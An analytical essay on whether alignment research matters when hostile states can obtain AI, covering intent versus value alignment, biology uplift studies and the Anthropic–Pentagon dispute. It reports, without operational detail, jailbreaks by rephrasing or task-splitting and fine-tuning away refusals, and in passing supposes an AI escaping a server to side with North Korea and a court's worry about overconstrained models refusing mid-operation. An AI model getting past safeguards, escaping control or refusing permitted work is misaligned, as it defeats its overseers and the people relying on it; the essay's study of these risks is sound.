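# Benevolent AI and hostile developers: the dual-use problem and the value of alignment work

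## The worry, stated as an argument

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people set for them rather than goals that training happened to produce. A common objection is that careful researchers can restrain only their own systems. A government that wants AI for weapons, or for attacks on its opponents, will build or copy a system without the restraints.

Eric Schmidt, who held senior posts at Google and its parent company from 2001 to 2017, described this worry to the BBC's Today programme in February 2025. "Think about North Korea, or Iran, or even Russia, who have some evil goal," he said, as quoted in the BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'*. He thought such states could adopt AI fast enough to do real harm with it, and his main example was a biological attack. He also feared an "Osama Bin Laden" scenario, in which one malevolent person takes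 over some part of modern life and uses it to harm innocent people.

Schmidt's remedies were government oversight of the companies that build AI and American export controls on the most powerful chips. In the BBC's account, he drew no conclusion about alignment research, but other people start from the same fear and go on to doubt its value. Whether that further step is justified depends on what else they assume.

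### Four premises

Written out, the objection looks like this:

1. AI is dual-use, which means usable for both beneficial and harmful ends.
2. Some states and groups intend to use AI against their opponents.
3. They can obtain capable AI whatever well-meaning developers do.
4. A developer's good intentions and alignment work bind only its own systems.

Therefore, benevolent development does not prevent harmful AI systems.

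A hostile developer, here, is a state or group that builds or adapts AI to harm its opponents, though which developers count as hostile depends on who is judging.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI is dual-use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, points out that systems that write working code also help people write malware. AI can predict new toxic chemicals as well as new drugs. The same experts found that state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, so hostile intent is real too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a steep rise in misuse over the past year. That rise is weaker evidence about hostile states than it looks, because part of it is sexual abuse imagery, including fake nudes of real people.

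The argument depends most on the premise about access, which is also the easiest to overstate. In its favour, Casper and colleagues estimate that the models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones, depending on the capability. But "whatever well-meaning developers do" is a strong claim, because somebody chose to publish those models and may have meant well. The premise is far more plausible if it claims only that a single careful developer cannot stop all the others from publishing. The premise also leaves out governments, which Schmidt looked to for a remedy. Export controls make sense only if somebody can still affect who gets capable AI.

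Knowing what an AI model physically is, and where in it a developer's good intentions end up, helps us judge the premise that those intentions bind only the developer's own systems. For example, a state's weapons programme could obtain a capable model and ask it for help making a biological weapon, and the model could comply.

### What the weapons programme gets hold of

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large number of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Nobody writes its rules by hand. In pre-training, developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes. This stage uses the most computing power, running for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It gives the model its broad knowledge, including whatever biology was in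 the data. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, or they have people rate its answers and reward the kind that gets good ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The strengths of the connections are numbers called the model's weights, and a finished model is in practice a very large file of them. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, copy it, study it and train it further. Many companies with frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) keep the file private and sell access over the internet, where they can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain.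 The developer cannot recall an open-weight model, because copies on private machines remain even if hosting sites take theirs down. A weapons programme that could never afford pre-training can therefore use a model that someone else has pre-trained, for the price of the hardware to run it.

Refusal training is the part of post-training meant to keep a model from helping people do harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. But models often also reject innocent questions that contain a risky-looking word, such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts with "How do I shoot someone?" Kim and Kim split the training answers into a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request is bad. Training on the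 explanations alone reduced false refusals and left the model about as safe. Models learn to refuse from examples, and the choice of examples matters a good deal.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can still have dangerous knowledge in its weights. Users without access to the weights sometimes extract it by rephrasing a request or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. One project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though the success rate of such attacks has been falling. A weapons programme that has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) note in *Misalignment or misuse?* that tiny amounts of further training are enough. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the data before pre-training so that the model never learns it. Casper and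 colleagues rate this as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, but it protects only the models of developers who choose to use it.

### Aligned with whom?

Xue and colleagues call refusal training "safety alignment". Used this way, "alignment" covers both a model's obedience to the people in charge of it and its refusal to do harm. The weapons programme wants the obedience and has removed the refusals, so any argument about how alignment affects hostile developers has to distinguish the two.

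Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at the AI company OpenAI, defined alignment in a way that is close to obedience. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition concerns motive rather than success, so an assistant who buys apples because he believes his employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Christiano also sets aside the problem of working out which thing is right. In an interview with Filan (2021), he gave the property the more specific name "intent alignment" and called a system misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want. A system's principal is its operator or, more generally, the person or body whose goals it serves.

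The definition doesn't limit who the principal may be. If the principal is the weapons programme, a model that does exactly what the programme asks is intent-aligned. It is also dangerous, in good part because it is aligned, since nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing something else. A model that went on refusing after the programme had retrained it would be misaligned. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) adopts Christiano's definition, treats the developer as the person whose intentions count, and accepts that a developer who wants to can use alignment to make a system more dangerous.

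A better target for alignment might rule out the weapons programme. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers six candidates: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Following intentions instead of instructions deals with the King Midas problem, in which a man gets literally what he asked for and not what he wanted, but it doesn't help when the principal intends harm. Revealed preferences, which are observed in the principal's behaviour, are no better, because some preferences are malicious. Informed preferences, which are what the principal would want if rational and fully informed, can be malicious too. Gabriel cites Hume's view that reason and information are compatible with any goal, and the people running a weapons programme can be well informed and still want the weapon. Gabriel thinks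 a system that served people's interests would be less likely to hurt others, but theft can be in the thief's interest. Only a system that acts on values has a standard by which it could refuse its principal.

Value alignment means that an AI system acts on defensible moral values, and so may refuse its principal. A value-aligned model would refuse to help the weapons programme. But people can disagree about which values are defensible. Gabriel says the system does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society", and he counts the question of who chooses the principles as one of two major difficulties for the proposal. The people running the weapons programme have their own view of what they ought to do and probably think they have good reason to build the weapon. Even if everyone agreed on the values, those people could still pick an obedient model over a value-aligned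 one.

Harm from the programme's model belongs under misuse, although a standard definition has to be broadened to include it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind paper about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of intellectual tasks). It defines misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. These definitions make sense for a company that worries about its customers and its products, but they don't fit a weapons programme that trained the model itself, because the developer intends the harm.

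It seems better to leave the developer out of both definitions. Misuse is harm that a person or state deliberately causes with an AI system that does what they ask, and misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its principal did not intend. Under these definitions, the weapons programme is plainly misusing AI. Its model could also be misaligned, if it pursued goals the programme did not intend.

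### What follows about alignment research

People who accept that developing benevolent AI does not prevent harmful systems tend to conclude that alignment research is insufficient, that it is worth less than its supporters believe, or that it does harm. These conclusions are easy to confuse in conversation, but the four premises support only the first.

That much does follow. The weapons programme has a capable model, and no outside developer's alignment work governs how that model behaves, so no amount of such work is enough by itself to stop the programme. Researchers in the field mostly agree with the objection in this form. Shah and colleagues treat misuse as a separate problem from misalignment, and propose to counter it by securing model weights, restricting access and using AI to harden society's defences. Casper and colleagues made societal resilience a main pillar of their 2026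 research agenda, arguing that efforts to prevent harm had shown gaps. Christiano told Filan in 2021 that AI carries many risks other than misalignment.

Safeguards can hinder a hostile state even if they are insufficient to stop it. A state programme that rents access to a company's model, and does not hold the weights, still has to get past the company's refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans.

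The conclusion that alignment is worth less requires a further premise, that alignment is meant to stop weapons programmes. Its purpose is to keep AI systems from pursuing goals that their principals never gave them, and that danger does not shrink because North Korea also has a model. Similarly, a country benefits from keeping its own reactors from melting down, even though this does nothing about its neighbour's bomb. In the same interview, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. A critic can dispute the number, but would need more than facts about hostile developers to do so.

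A better version of the claim is that if a hostile developer is going to ruin everything anyway, safe systems elsewhere protect a future that will never arrive. How much this reduces the value of alignment work depends on how likely that catastrophe is. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in ten chance of a hostile developer causing a catastrophe that wipes out all the good alignment could do, and that alignment research doesn't affect that chance. Alignment work then keeps nine tenths of its value. It would keep only a small fraction if the catastrophe were close to certain. One could also argue that the same money and talent would do much more good elsewhere, such as in protecting model weights from theft. Either claim might be true, but the four premises include no probabilities and no comparison with other uses of the resources.

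The claim that alignment research does harm depends on a causal link between the work of well-meaning researchers and the weapons programme's capabilities. Such a link is plausible because the programme wants its model to be intent-aligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue for an alignment-misuse tradeoff, in which methods that lower the risk of misalignment raise the risk of misuse. But they note that current techniques' failure to prevent misuse does not yet imply that those techniques facilitate it. Establishing that they do would require identifying a technique the weapons programme could use and showing that the programme would have done less well without it.

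## Why the same AI can serve medicine and weapons

People can do harm with almost anything, including scissors, so the premise that AI is dual-use is easy to accept partly because it is so weak. The objection also requires that AI give a hostile developer real help with something dangerous, and that this help be hard to separate from the benefits. Biology and chemistry are good fields in which to check both conditions, because people there have argued about dual use for decades and researchers have measured how much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory.

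### From civilian goods to research

The term "dual use" comes from arms control, where it usually describes a technology intended for civilians that also has military uses. *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (Forge, 2009) traces the term back at least to 1993, when the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment applied it to technologies and products that had legitimate uses and also went into weapons of mass destruction. Older policies tried to stop such goods from spreading, for example through export controls.

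The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) repeats that definition but focuses mostly on the broader concern that the techniques biologists use to improve human life could also serve bioterrorists. The Council worried about research itself as well as its products. It wanted biosafety committees to approve seven types of risky study in advance, including any that would make an infectious agent more lethal. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a later article on synthetic biology, treats the Council's work as a departure from the older policies on technologies and materials.

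Civilian uses of a technology can be harmful and military uses good. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, imagine a drug supplier that releases a pathogen to sell more of its medicine, which would be a harmful civilian use. An army that studies a germ to protect people against an expected attack might be doing good, though some of what it learned would probably help an attacker too. Sorting AI systems into civilian and military ones therefore wouldn't show which are dangerous.

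Forge wanted a definition of dual-use that could exclude everyday objects such as scissors. He counts research, know-how and physical objects as possible dual-use items, provided that weapons are not their main purpose. Such an item is dual-use if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will put it into an improvised one. Whether an item qualifies can change with time and place. In his example, scissors become dual-use at airport security and stop being dual-use when the passenger leaves the baggage claim.

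AI is obviously dual-use if the term means usable for both good and harm. On Forge's definition, AI is dual-use only if somebody is able and willing to make weapons with it, and we have to find out whether anyone is.

### The researcher who means well

In 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. They had been trying to make an infectious contraceptive for mice, which periodically overrun parts of the country. Miller and Selgelid use the case to state the dual-use dilemma. The scientists had good reason to do the work because it might have ended the plagues of mice, but they also had good reason not to, because a terrorist group might apply the result to smallpox and produce a strain that resists the available vaccines.

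The scientists intended no harm, and Miller and Selgelid trace the dilemma to what other people may do. Thieves may steal a dangerous agent, for example, or governments may put someone else's findings to malevolent use. Douglas (2014) adds in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* that the problem arises only when the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether the researcher may go ahead. Researchers in this position have often appealed to what Douglas calls scientific isolationism, roughly the view that scientists may decide what to work on without morally assessing how others are likely to use the results.

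One objection to benevolent AI is that good intentions restrain only the people who have them. The National Research Council had already faced a version of this objection in biology. It accepted that regulating only American researchers would have little effect because biological information and tools are so widely distributed. It still recommended American oversight, together with an international forum to encourage similar measures around the world. Someone who accepts the objection can still try to bring more people under such rules.

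### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to propose new drugs. Its software generates molecules and scores them, rewarding predicted medical effects and penalising predicted toxicity. The organisers of a 2021 Swiss government conference on weapons and new technology invited the company to talk about how someone might misuse such tools. The staff had barely considered the question before. For the talk, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, then ran the software.

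In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including several known chemical warfare agents that were not in its training data. The team needed only a bit of programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," Urbina told the magazine.

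The company had never built anything for designing weapons, but its drug software could be used that way because avoiding toxic molecules requires predicting which ones are toxic. Better predictions make the drugs safer and would also make a search for poisons more effective.

The team published the experiment in 2022, and its result is easy to overstate. In six hours, the software produced a list of molecules with predicted toxicity. The team synthesised none of them and did not check whether anyone could. The known agents on the list suggest that the predictions weren't nonsense, but chemists had found those agents long before, without AI. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the spectre of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that we already have enough chemical warfare agents. That seems right about a state with an established programme, which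 is unlikely to be short of poisons. It is a weaker reply to another of the team's fears, that software could help people get around the lists of chemicals that governments watch.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Someone still has to turn a list, or a chatbot's advice, into a physical substance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with that in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks model building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in.

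The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without any AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous requests, so filtering couldn't have affected the results. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). This difference is very weak evidence of an effect, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. A higher share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about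 six days sooner.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helps a beginner a little, may not help at all, and is unlikely to triple the chance of success. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which is consistent with a modest benefit.

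Some of the reasons were mundane. The models often got details wrong when participants asked for specific sequences and materials, and beginners may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

The result is only partly reassuring. The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it recorded. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the recorded rates, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for the newest ones. However, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to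 obtain materials in secret, so a real attempt would be harder.

The choice of participants matters most for the objection about hostile states. The trial offers some evidence about Schmidt's lone "Bin Laden" figure, but a state weapons programme would employ trained biologists, who can ask sharper questions and reject bad answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more from AI for this reason. However, experts also need less help, and the trial can't show which effect is larger.

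### What developers now report

Developers test newer models themselves, and their published judgments are more worrying than the trial's results. In June 2025, the month the trial began, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its next models to reach the high-risk class in its safety framework. The company thought they might let people with no scientific background create dangerous biological agents.

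Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, explains that a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon with catastrophic potential and deploy it. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and well-resourced teams. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and has released it with matching protections. Treating a model this way does not necessarily mean the company has proof of those capabilities, since it can decide to apply protections before it has proof that a model needs them. This caution and the year of progress in between may partly explain why these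 judgments look more alarming than the trial.

A state weapons programme is closer to the people described in the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross that threshold, but it called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that intend harm. This is the best support so far for the stronger form of the first premise, though it is a developer's assessment of its own product and nobody has tested it with such a group.

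According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to be about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer wording requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic described this as a clarification, but it reads like a higher bar, because a model could help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. When Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, outside reviewers at MCNAIR found that the public evidence depended on evaluations that take so much human work that other people can't easily repeat them.

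### AI and uranium

Nuclear technology is the obvious precedent for restricting a dual-use technology, since governments have managed to restrict access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. The National Research Council called it futile to imagine that anyone could physically restrict access to dangerous pathogens and biotechnologies in the same way. Whether the nuclear precedent applies to AI depends a good deal on which stage of AI development we mean.

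Training a frontier model from scratch is the stage most like the nuclear case, because the specialised chips are scarce, few companies can make them, and a building full of them is hard to hide. After training, the similarity mostly ends. Stolen plutonium can make only a limited number of bombs, and its owner knows that it is gone. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model and can make more copies for almost nothing, while the owner still has the original.

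Forge points out that a single failure to control an object need not be permanent, whereas people who have learned how to make a weapon can't unlearn it. Model weights don't fit neatly into this distinction, because they are an object in the sense that someone made the file, but they spread like knowledge once anyone can download them.

Harmful use of a finished model is also hard to detect. To an outsider, Urbina's experiment would have looked like ordinary drug discovery. Biology has long had the same problem on a much larger scale. The Soviet organisation Biopreparat worked on biological weapons under civilian cover from 1972 until at least 1992, although the Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning them. By the early 1990s the whole Soviet programme involved more than 60,000 people. If a programme of that size could hide behind civilian science, a few people running a downloaded model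 face little risk of detection.

But a state with an excellent AI adviser still needs fissile material, such as plutonium, to build a nuclear weapon, and controls on that material work as well as they did before. Access to some pathogens is also restricted. Smallpox, for instance, officially exists in only two secure laboratories. Good AI weakens knowledge barriers but leaves most physical ones in place, so how much it helps a weapons programme depends on which kind was holding the programme back.

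The last difference is generality. Nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, but few enough that inspectors can visit the plants and account for the plutonium. A general AI model can help with both a tax form and a vaccine, and its dangers are also spread across unrelated fields. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes a system that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected computer systems and develop ways to exploit them. The people who repair those systems also need to find the flaws, and often need to develop exploits for them. Machine vision can guide a drone to a diseased crop or to a soldier. No single inspectorate has the expertise to cover all these fields.

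### Cutting out the dangerous part

The dangerous part of the drug company's software is at least identifiable. It is the component that predicts toxicity, together with the choice to reward or penalise toxicity. The company could keep that component on its own servers and show customers only the results, and Urbina's team proposed tighter access of this kind. Deleting the component would make the software worse at finding safe drugs.

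A general model stores what it learns about biology in the same weights as its ability to follow an argument or plan a series of steps. Long after the developer has finished building it, a user can misuse it by asking for something different, without reversing an objective.

In the laboratory trial, the models were most useful for routine cell culture, which vaccine researchers also do, and gave participants workable step-by-step instructions. A developer who managed to remove that ability would have spoiled the model for a lot of medicine. One who removed only the notorious facts about dangerous pathogens would have left the model able to guide people patiently through laboratory work. Filtering the training data works best on material that has little use outside weapons, but much of the knowledge needed for a weapons programme is useful elsewhere too.

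Companies therefore rely heavily on screening users and requests, using filters and account checks around a model that keeps most of its abilities. Screening is also imperfect, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons scientist can send exactly the same question, and the developer has to guess who is asking. But it gives the developer a chance to refuse, as long as the weapons programme has no copy of the model's weights.

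## Who counts as benevolent and who as hostile

A company that screens its users has to decide whom to refuse, which is harder than the objection to benevolent AI suggests. The objection divides developers into well-meaning and hostile ones, but the drug company's software needed only a small change to look for poisons instead of medicines, and many well-meaning developers sell to armies.

### Motive, design, use and effect

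People who call an AI system benevolent may be talking about the developer's motive for building it, its design purpose (what the developer built it to do), the user's purpose on a given occasion, or the effect of that use. A system that is benevolent in one of these senses is often benevolent in the others, so it is tempting to infer one from another.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had a good motive and designed its software to find drugs. A poisoner who got hold of the software and reversed the scoring would have a bad purpose, but we couldn't infer anything about the company's motive from that. If the poisoner couldn't make the molecules, the misuse might still have no effect. Urbina's team ran its own search for poisons to warn people, so even that use can have a decent purpose. The poisoner would also have changed what the software is for, so a hostile developer can be someone who adapts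 AI as well as someone who builds it.

The design purpose of a targeting system is to harm. An engineer may build one to protect her country from invasion, and the army may use it for that, as Ukraine does with its AI-guided drones. If the invader captures and copies the system, the design purpose stays the same, but the user's purpose changes from defence to conquest. Even when the user's purpose is self-defence, the effect can be bad, since a defender's missile can hit a block of flats.

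A filter that blocks certain messages could stop fraud or keep people from learning about a protest. Developers can also use alignment methods to make a chatbot avoid political topics. The official who orders the censorship may sincerely believe that he is protecting public order, but that makes little difference to the people who can't read the news. When it censors, the filter is working exactly as its developer intended.

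Motive seems the worst of the four guides to how dangerous a system is, but it is still some evidence of what the developer will do next, such as whether it will turn away a bad customer. The objection moves from good intentions to harmful systems, and whether that step is justified depends largely on who uses the system and for what.

### An AI aligned with North Korea

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, usually takes "misalignment", when applied to AI agents acting on their own, to mean having different values from some other agent. An AI can therefore be misaligned with some people and not with others. In this sense, an AI aligned with North Korea is aligned with someone other people don't want it to be aligned with, rather than misaligned in the abstract. If OpenAI builds an AI that is aligned with the United States and not with North Korea, Barnett regards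 that as mostly the same problem in reverse.

This seems right about intent alignment, since the principal can be anyone. Barnett also asked whether an AI that escaped from a server and sided with North Korea would be a technical or a political problem. It seems to be both. The model has defied the developer it was supposed to serve, which is a technical failure, and joined a state that the developer opposes, which is a political problem. An obedient model that North Korea trained for itself raises only the political problem.

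Barnett doubts that misalignment explains much about war. Agents with different values can live together under law, and he thinks wars are better described as a breakdown of the institutions that normally keep the peace.

Some standards of hostile conduct apply to every side, so Barnett's symmetry doesn't mean that "hostile" is only what each side calls the other. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The Genocide Convention forbids genocide whoever commits it, and the treaty that the Soviet Union broke with its biological weapons programme bound every other member equally. In 2006, the Security Council unanimously demanded that North Korea stop testing nuclear weapons, with China and Russia voting in favour. In March 2022, 141 countries in the General Assembly voted to deplore Russia's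 invasion of Ukraine as aggression. Those countries have very different interests, which is some evidence that they weren't simply taking America's side.

These standards don't settle every dispute, because governments disagree about what counts as self-defence and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any finding against itself. The standards also apply to every country, so anyone who uses the Charter to judge Russia has to use it to judge the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

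Standards of this kind also apply to what a state does, not which state it is. A model that helped to plan a massacre would be hostile even if it were American, and a model that forecasts rice harvests isn't hostile in any useful sense just because it's North Korean.

### Google's pledge

Careful developers also work for armed forces. In 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review. That was what it was designed to do, but the military could still use it to help choose whom to strike. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the company decided not to renew the contract.

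Google then published a set of AI principles. It pledged not to build weapons or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance technology that violates international norms. But it said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. Project Maven continued with other suppliers.

In February 2025, Google removed its 2018 pledge about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other things. Google's motives may have been equally good in 2018 and 2025. If so, good motives are compatible with both making the pledge and dropping it, and outsiders can't rely on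 them to predict what a company will sell.

### The terms Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already doing a good deal of military work when it fell out with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers, and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), they also permitted weapons development. But the rules had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans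 and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting an AI system kill without a person making the decision.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. It wanted a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law doesn't offer much protection against such surveillance.

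Anthropic's restriction on surveillance protects only Americans. Its rules let the Pentagon analyse foreign intelligence, so they offer little reassurance to people in other countries. This is a normal position for an American company, but it means that even the developer usually seen as careful set some of its limits by nationality.

The Pentagon denied wanting either of the uses Anthropic had refused. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If we take him at his word, the dispute was mostly about who decides how the military may use Anthropic's AI.

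Pete Hegseth, the department's head, met Anthropic on 24 February. He called its concerns understandable but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military contracts, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to meet defence needs. The California court later pointed out that invoking that law would have meant that the company was essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

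Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a supporting memo that the department would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party". Two days after the date on that memo, he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said they were very close to agreement.

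### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description, since it could not access a model once the Pentagon had it. The court also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public.

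A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. That law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks is manipulation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges disagreed partly about whether a developer's motive matters when its customer is worried about effects. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but he thought the law applied to what a supplier does to its product, regardless of why. The dissenting judge would have required malice, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

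That worry has some merit, because an army that depends on a model needs to know when the model will refuse. In the passage quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court's majority imagined "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and wrecking an important operation. A value-aligned model is a problem for any principal that wants obedience, including a democratic government.

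But the evidence that Claude would fail in this way was weak. According to Steptoe, the majority relied on Claude's refusals to researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's supposed assertion that a possible operation would break its terms. The California court described what appear to be the same episodes differently. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other episode, an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

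On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

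For now, the California court's injunction still blocks the designation it struck down, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts under the other law, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The California court's account of the negotiations doesn't mention either as a use that Anthropic ultimately refused.

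### Whether to supply an army

The main argument for military work is that democracies have to defend themselves. If every careful developer refused, an army facing an invasion would have to buy from careless ones or do without. This argument is narrower than the claim that good developers should build the most powerful systems before their rivals do. Amodei accepts a version of the defense argument, and has said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

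The Pentagon had other suppliers available. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Project Maven had already shown that when one supplier withdraws, another may continue the work. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was a competitor who had just lost a customer, so his opinion isn't strong evidence about OpenAI's terms.

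In a brief to the appeals court, seventeen former national security officials argued for keeping Anthropic as a supplier. They cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, as a sign of what the country would lose by excluding the company. They also warned that developers will be reluctant to set any safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for ones it dislikes, as MeriTalk reported in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

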